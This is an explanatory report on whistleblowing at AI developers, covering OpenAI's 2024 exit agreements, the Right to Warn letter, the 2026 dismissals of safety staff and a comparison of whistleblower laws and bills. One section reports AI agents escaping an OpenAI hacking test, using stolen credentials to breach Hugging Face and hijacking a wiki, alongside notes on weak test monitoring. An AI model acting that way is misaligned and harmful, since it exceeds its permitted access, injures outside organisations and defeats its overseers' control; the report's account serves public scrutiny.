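Unlike turning down severance, which leaves a person no worse off than before the offer, losing vested equity means losing pay for work already done. Shares in a private company are also difficult to sell, because staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to investors. By excluding a former employee from these sales, the company can make their shares useless for years without cancelling any.

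### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024), those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, and even acknowledging the agreement would breach it.

Vox then published the documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their shares, but in at least two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within seven days. It told another that not signing "could impact your equity". After a third refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers.

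*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by two critics of the agreements, quotes the main clauses. Signatories had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. The non-disparagement clause covered statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A measured warning about a dangerous model might have fallen outside that wording, but few people would risk their savings on that interpretation. The post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, but this figure comes from a list of former staff, not from signed agreements, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed.

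The agreements may not have been enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people shares they had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the shares had always been conditional, because the founding documents of the company that held them allowed them to be cancelled. It dropped the terms before a court had to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. Time reported that the equity he stood to lose was worth about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be free to criticise it later. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him, so refusing the new terms left him free to give his opinion of the company but not to disclose confidential information.

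Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still held the shares, though he had earlier believed he had given up the money, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. People often describe him, incorrectly, as having given it up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first report. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed the founding documents in April 2023. Those documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives do sign long documents without reading them closely,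 but he was still responsible for the terms.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also removed the clause from its exit papers and released people who had already agreed to it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". At least one person, who had left when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, got an email that cancelled the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He felt unable to say publicly that he was free to speak until he had asked OpenAI for permission.

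In July, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* says that Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared their letter. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- made no exception to the ban on criticism for reports to the commission;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
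- kept the terms themselves secret;
- made staff give up rewards that the law offers to whistleblowers.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit terms. Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for records of every request employees had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. Those records could have shown whether the consent rule had stopped anyone from reporting.

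### What refusing could cost

Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested equity and about $350,000 in other savings, roughly Kokotajlo's proportions. Assume that:

- legal advice before deciding costs $10,000;
- there is a 10 per cent chance that the company cancels the shares if the employee refuses to sign;
- suing to recover them costs $300,000, with a 50 per cent chance of success;
- an employee who wins gets the shares back but not the legal costs.

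If the company cancels the shares and the employee sues, the average loss is $300,000 plus half of $2 million, or $1.3 million. With a 10 per cent chance of cancellation, that adds $130,000 to the $10,000 spent on initial advice, so refusing costs $140,000 on average. The average cost is $23,000 if the chance of cancellation is 1 per cent and $660,000 if it is 50 per cent.

The average understates the threat, because a lawsuit also puts the rest of the family's savings at risk. An employee who accepts the cancellation still has $340,000, while one who sues and loses has $40,000. A cautious person might therefore not sue even with a good case, and a company that knows this has less reason to worry about whether its terms are legal.

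The chance that OpenAI would cancel shares matters most, and its staff had little way to estimate it. If Altman was right that the company had never taken anyone's shares, the chance may have been very low. But staff had received emails warning them about their equity, and the secrecy clause discouraged former colleagues from comparing experiences.

Wigand had no such uncertainty, since Brown & Williamson had already stopped his benefits and sued him. He had less money at stake than Kokotajlo but needed it more urgently, for a child's daily care. He also had poor prospects in his industry, while Kokotajlo's skills were in demand. Wigand negotiated alone over terms written specifically for him. OpenAI had used similar agreements for hundreds of people, so publicity about one refusal threatened its reputation with people it hoped to hire, and the company backed down within a week.

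Money may not be the main reason people stay quiet, though. One former employee, who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote under the canaries post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They blamed confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over colleagues and research partners, and many researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. They had already sold all their OpenAI shares, so they had less to lose than Kokotajlo. But they were right that removing a ban on criticism does little for someone whose criticism depends on confidential information.

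### Where AI developers stand in 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was still facing protests over a similar promise. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that staff had petitioned managers to remove a non-disparagement clause that binds them even after they leave. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had always encouraged open discussion of safety. It has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not updated the old ones. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) also reports that the easier terms apply to new hires.

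If Google really won't enforce the old clauses, it would lose very little by cancelling them. Until it cancels them, former staff have to trust that future managers will honour a spokesperson's statement. One employee suspected that an unenforceable clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

After a critic said that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had asked some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024 that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity. He acknowledged that it had routinely included them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, and said it was removing them. He added that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

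OpenAI's 2024 reversal left its confidentiality rules in place. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this.

Shares can also discourage criticism even when no clause forbids it, since a damaging disclosure may lower their value. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Fortune he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period ended. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho still called AI developers overvalued.

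Jacob Coxon avoided this conflict at Anthropic by resigning after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He would have lost those shares by leaving even if he had said nothing, so his case differs from Kokotajlo's. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### What companies have good reason to protect

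An AI developer has secrets that a competitor or hostile government would pay a great deal for, such as its training methods and the files that contain a finished model. It may also know how to get past a model's safeguards, and publishing that could hurt people. It has the same worry about the outsiders it hires. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about their trade secrets.

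Confidentiality can also help safety work, because developers are more likely to show dangerous results to researchers they trust to keep a promise. The former employee at METR gave this as a reason for honouring agreements. A severance deal can reasonably settle legal claims, and a mutual ban on criticism protects the employee from a hostile reference.

None of this justifies a lifelong, one-sided ban on criticism. A nondisclosure agreement already covers the company's secrets, so a non-disparagement clause mainly adds a ban on criticism based on public information. Making vested shares depend on either promise is even harder to defend, because the employee has already done the work that earned the shares.

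### Rules that limit these agreements

Most of the legal limits protect reports of lawbreaking, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but knows of no broken law has fewer options.

| Rule | Does it protect a warning about a lawful danger? |
|---|---|
| Decisions and rules on nuclear workers' agreements | Yes, if the nuclear regulator is responsible for the matter |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only if the company may also have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors |
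| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No, the person must suspect a violation of law |
| California's law on separation agreements | No, it protects information about unlawful acts |
| Washington State's law on employee secrecy | Possibly, if the conduct offends a clear public policy |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger |

Nuclear workers have the clearest protection. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, settled a retaliation complaint against his employer, Brown & Root, on terms that restricted him from testifying about safety. The Labor Secretary struck out that restriction in 1989 but upheld the rest of the settlement. An appeals court ruled that the Secretary had to accept or reject the whole settlement, and in 1993 the Secretary rejected it. This gives employers a reason to leave such terms out,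 since one illegal clause can lead the Secretary to reject the entire settlement.

In *Connecticut Light & Power v. Secretary of Labor* (1996), another appeals court went further and held that merely offering a nuclear worker a settlement with a gag clause could be illegal retaliation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also bans terms that discourage workers from bringing it "potential violations or other matters" within its responsibilities, and "other matters" includes dangers that break no rule. Neither protection extends to AI developers, and both mainly cover reports to officials, not the press.

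Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, prohibits impeding anyone from telling the commission about a possible securities law violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get its lawyers' permission before discussing the investigations, although the SEC knew of no one this had stopped. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that kept clients from contacting the commission on their own initiative.

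The rule also applies to private companies, as OpenAI was in 2024. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower rewards, a practice also alleged at OpenAI. But the SEC decides whether to act, and a fine does not compensate the employee and can be trivial for a large company.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can't use trade secret law against an engineer who gives a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't claim extra damages and legal fees from that employee under the Act. Whistleblowers Blog lists the Act among the laws that the OpenAI complainants' lawyers invoked. The Act would not have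 helped Kokotajlo publish an opinion. Its text covers claims under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract.

California requires employers to give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have met that requirement, so the rule would have done little to relieve the pressure to sign. Washington State voids agreements to keep quiet about certain kinds of illegal treatment at work, or about conduct "against a clear mandate of public policy". A court could read that phrase to include concealing a serious hazard, but an employee who relied on that reading would be taking a risk. Florida's sunshine law is no safer for someone warning about a new AI model, because it applies only after a product has injured somebody.

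British law is especially relevant to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and the worker doesn't need to allege a crime. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to the employer or a regulator. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and usually must have already raised the problem or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up.

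The danger must also be "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) took to mean more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who believes a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster may have no protection for saying so.

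## Warnings and dismissals at AI developers since 2024

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told former employees that they could keep their shares. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed four people who had worked on safety or argued about it. The company says the dismissals were unrelated to their concerns.

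### The Right to Warn letter

The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company. The signers thought ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them, from misinformation to human extinction, were not yet regulated.

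They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

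The last is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide when to reveal a secret. The signers conceded that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that people should first try a good anonymous process once one existed. But an employee would still have to judge whether that process had failed, and a mistaken disclosure could help a competitor or a hacker.

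The letter did not disclose a particular hazard. Of the five signers who still worked at an AI developer, four, all at OpenAI, withheld their names. A week earlier, VentureBeat reported, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, but many of its members were company directors, so it was not the independent organisation the signers wanted.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account may explain why they wanted anonymity even when writing to the board. After a security incident at OpenAI, he sent the directors a memo about security. He says he got an official warning for it, and that when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he was told the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. The blogger thezvi relays this account in *OpenAI #8* and finds it alarming if true, but it is only Aschenbrenner's version of events.

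People who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 criticised it under their own names. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its team on controlling future AI systems, wrote in a May post that the company should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI's leaders replied that they were willing to delay releases to meet their safety standard. Miles Brundage left in October, complaining in a post that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. Fortune (2024) reported that he had shown a draft of the post to Sam Altman. Both men felt free to criticise the company's priorities, but neither post leaked test results.

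### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, most public warnings about losing control of AI were predictions. In July of that year, a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Chan reports that they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for their task.

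According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers and harshly criticize OpenAI, but the order of events does not depend on their opinion. Hugging Face, the victim, was a technology company that could investigate its own servers, while people with PFOS in their blood had no comparable way to detect it.

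OpenAI took longer to notify other victims. Its agents hijacked a German-language wiki, and the company kept quiet until outside researchers discovered it. Koch says this took weeks, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says OpenAI had reportedly known for months. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Altman admitted that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

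Months before the breach, at least two insiders warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

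On 29 October OpenAI said that new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. That suggests the two employees were right about monitoring, although an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, got six days of access, which critics thought was too little. METR published its report on 26 August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation.

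About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, and Fortune was covering the controversy by 5 October. The three published a letter about it on 8 October, and OpenAI defended itself the next day.

OpenAI says the dismissed safety team members "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR. Its public statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), refers to a "thorough investigation" and "clear policies" but also gives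 no details.

The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says he heard, in conversation and not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people.
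- Wang says it was because she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it, but they had not finished. She says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor OpenAI's Astra model.

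OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but a company that believes its secrets are leaking would reasonably be suspicious of messages it can no longer read. Some of the information at issue could be useful to an attacker because, according to Bloomberg, it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

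Both sides could also be sincere. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material, so he decided what counted as sensitive. OpenAI may have defined it differently. Without the messages or the policies, an outsider can't tell whether he broke the company's rules.

It is too early to call the three employees whistleblowers, because nobody has shown that they disclosed a hazard their employer wanted to hide. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

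OpenAI has been far more restrained than Brown & Williamson, which circulated 500 pages about Jeffrey Wigand. But because OpenAI has given so little detail, staff who still have to deal with evaluators don't know which conversations could end their careers. The three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

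### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, objected to a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws*, a statement by the campaign group Demand Progress that relies on The Wall Street Journal.

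OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She denies discriminating against anyone. According to TechSpot, a male colleague made the accusation, and OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

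*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protection, points out that Beiermeister's dismissal came within weeks of her objections, but accepts that retaliation is almost impossible to prove. The EPA's inspector general was able to read managers' emails and compare how they had treated other staff. Anyone judging Beiermeister's case from outside has only the timing and two conflicting statements, which is not enough to decide it.

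### The protest at Google DeepMind

The dispute at Google DeepMind is about employees' right to speak in future. In October 2026, two of its researchers resigned over the company's military work. According to IBTimes UK, their departure led British colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Google has since dropped the clause for new hires.

Many Google employees had signed the agreement as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told The Washington Post anonymously that the public "deserves to know" and that people often hear about possible harms only when staff speak out.

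Google's promise not to enforce the clause against former employees does nothing for someone who still works there.

| Who | What they disclosed, and to whom | Terms that applied | What happened | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn signers, 2024 | No specific hazard; a public request for protection | Confidentiality agreements | Six stayed anonymous | The demands and seven names |
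| Beiermeister, January 2026 | Objections to adult mode, inside OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI dismissed her | The timing and each side's statement |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, autumn 2026 | Disputed; OpenAI alleges they mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI's information policies | OpenAI dismissed them | Korbak's role with METR, but not what the three shared |
| DeepMind staff, November 2026 | Objections to their contracts, to managers and a newspaper | Lifelong non-disparagement clause | Google changed new contracts only | That the clause exists, because Google is removing it |

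### How far the comparison with tobacco and PFAS goes

Victor DeNoble had evidence from rats pressing levers and Kris Hansen had evidence from blood samples, but the worst dangers in the Right to Warn letter were forecasts that no laboratory result could settle. The Hugging Face incident narrowed that difference. It is now documented that agents can escape a test and attack another company, but it is still a forecast that a future system could escape human control altogether. An escape during testing is useful evidence in much the same way as an animal study, since people can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means outside the test.

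Warnings about AI systems can go out of date faster than warnings about tobacco or chemicals. 3M's results from the 1970s still applied in 1998 because PFOS was the same molecule. An AI developer may replace a model within months and say that it has fixed the problem. A warning that arrives eleven years late, as DeNoble's did, would be about a system nobody uses any more.

Lawsuits also work differently for AI. Wilbur Tennant could sue DuPont because his cattle had died, and his lawyer could then demand the company's papers. Some people harmed by AI can do the same, and Hugging Face has an obvious injury to sue over. The A.V. Club reports that in November 2026 parents in North Carolina sued Google over AI features on a school laptop that they say encouraged a seventh grader to kill herself. Discovery in a case like that could show what a company knew about chatbots and vulnerable children.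 It would be much less likely to reach research on whether a future model might escape control, and no one can claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened.

Insiders may therefore matter more for the gravest AI risks than they did for tobacco, where courts eventually forced companies to release millions of pages of documents. Officials could obtain some of the evidence about AI without insiders. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

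Letters from Congress have achieved less. In August, Rep. Greg Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of the Hugging Face incident (*Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI pointed to its own reports and those of METR and Redwood Research. In September, Casar told OpenAI and Anthropic that their unwillingness to provide what he had asked for was "deeply concerning". Henry Waxman had similar trouble getting information from Philip Morris.

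AI researchers can probably find another job more easily than tobacco whistleblowers could. Wigand ended up teaching at a school, whereas Jacob Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he resigned with a public warning. But few companies train the most capable models, and an accusation of mishandling secrets could deter any of them from hiring a researcher. Independent evaluators such as METR are an alternative, though they need the developers' cooperation. The old confidentiality agreement also stays in force, so a researcher who moves to a competitor still can't tell the public what the previous employer's tests found.

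## Whistleblower laws and bills for AI developers compared with the older regimes

Richard Purdy could have used the Toxic Substances Control Act if 3M had dismissed him, because PFOS is a chemical. No federal law specifically protects people who warn about an AI model, though Congress is considering several proposals. California passed a law that does in 2025, while New York, the European Union and Britain mostly rely on general whistleblower laws.

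### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reports that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed that threshold. Staff at other AI developers could not be sure the law covered them.

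Under California's general whistleblower statute, any employee may report a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53. For example, an employee could tell the state attorney general that a large developer had made misleading claims about safety or had failed to report a serious incident within 15 days.

The rules are stricter for dangers that break no law. Only "covered employees" may report these, and the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines them as people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

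- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A developer is not allowed to write a contract that stops covered employees from reporting these dangers to a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the attorney general or a federal authority. According to FindLaw's text, retaliation cases use the same "contributing factor" and "clear and convincing" tests as the nuclear law. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting the employee before deciding the case, and must consider whether the retaliation is frightening colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal, whereas an appeal under the environmental laws suspends a judge's order to reinstate someone.

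Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give an employee who reports a monthly update and inform their directors every quarter.

### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's general law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry. They may report a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, to a supervisor or a public body. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can count as such a danger. Workers must usually try to tell the employer first.

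New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to California's SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law will let insiders report breaches of the act.

The EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a much wider group than the American laws, including volunteers, job applicants, contractors' staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for a report. Whistleblowers may go public if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities have not acted in time. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, including by copying documents, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. None of the American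 laws or proposals for AI addresses copied documents as clearly.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it would not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer who says a developer has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach.

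Britain's Employment Rights Act protects people who warn about likely dangers, even when no law is being broken. It covers employees and many other workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, but usually not people who are genuinely self-employed.

### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. By June 2026, neither it nor its House companion had moved beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

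The U.S. Senate text protects current and former employees and contractors. They could report any of the following to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

The last of these would probably have covered the security memo that Leopold Aschenbrenner says led OpenAI to dismiss him.

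In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass that bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October. It is unclear whether the amendment will be in the final law.

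Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the bill would ban retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law. The summary does not mention dangers that break no law, but Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, which covers them.

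For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models. Trahan's office states in *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state laws against retaliation into national standards. That seems doubtful if the draft protects only reports of violations, since New York and California already go further. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition warned that overriding state laws would strip AI whistleblowers of critical protections.

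Many observers expected the draft to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In July, House members introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no whistleblower section. Grassley's bill has the opposite weakness, since it protects people who warn officials about a lawful danger but gives those officials no new power to stop it.

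The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and RAISE. California employees could probably still report breaches of the federal rules that replaced them under the state's general whistleblower law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

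### How the laws and proposals compare

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Overrides a confidentiality agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act (baseline) | Employees; former ones by OSHA's interpretation | Breaches of the Act; lawful dangers uncertain | The EPA; managers by the Labor Department's interpretation | Not expressly |
| SB 53 with California's general law | Employees, but not contractors; former staff not mentioned in SB 53 | Violations of law; catastrophic risks if a covered employee | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, state and federal authorities | Yes |
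| New York's section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisors and public bodies | Not expressly |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU law | Employers and authorities; the public in some cases | Yes, where necessary to reveal a breach |
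| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Current and former workers; few self-employed contractors | Violations of law; likely dangers to health or safety | Employers and regulators; others under stricter conditions | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations; badly handled dangers; security weaknesses | Managers, colleagues who can act, regulators, Congress | Yes, for protected reports |
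| Great American AI Act draft | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law | Managers and officials | Yes, for protected reports |

None of them pays rewards. The Great American AI Act offers much the same remedies as Grassley's bill, but the next table leaves it out because its summary gives little detail about procedure.

| Law or proposal | Deadline | What links the report to the retaliation | Where the case goes | Main remedies | Can a contract force arbitration? |
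|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 30 days | Motivating factor | Labor Department | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory and exemplary damages | The Act does not address this |
| SB 53 | Usually three years to sue | Contributing factor | State court | Damages, temporary orders, legal fees | SB 53 does not address this |
| New York | Two years | Employer acted because of the report | State court, with a jury | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | Section 740 does not address this |
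| EU | Each country sets its own | Employer must prove another reason | National courts or tribunals | Compensation, temporary protection | No |
| Britain | Three months, rising to six under a 2025 law | Main reason for dismissal; material influence on other harm | Employment tribunal | Compensation without a cap | Generally no |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably 90 days to complain | Contributing factor | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | No, not before seeking relief |

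Grassley's bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law, which gives an employee 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. That would have left time for the dismissed chemist who saw a lawyer after 40 days, but not for an engineer who waited four months. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) gives the bill's limit as six years, but that limit applies to lawsuits, which an employee may file only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days.

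### An engineer tells three people

Suppose an engineer believes that a model due for release next week poses a serious danger but breaks no law. She tells her manager on Monday, an outside evaluator on Wednesday and a journalist on Friday. The company then fires her.

| Law or proposal | Where protection stops |
|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, if the product were a chemical | Possibly at the manager, because she has no violation to report |
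| SB 53 | At the evaluator if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic; otherwise at the manager |
| New York | At the evaluator |
| EU | At the manager, unless she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| Britain | At the manager if the danger is unlikely; otherwise all three conversations could qualify |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment | At the evaluator, and perhaps earlier |
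| Great American AI Act draft | At the manager |

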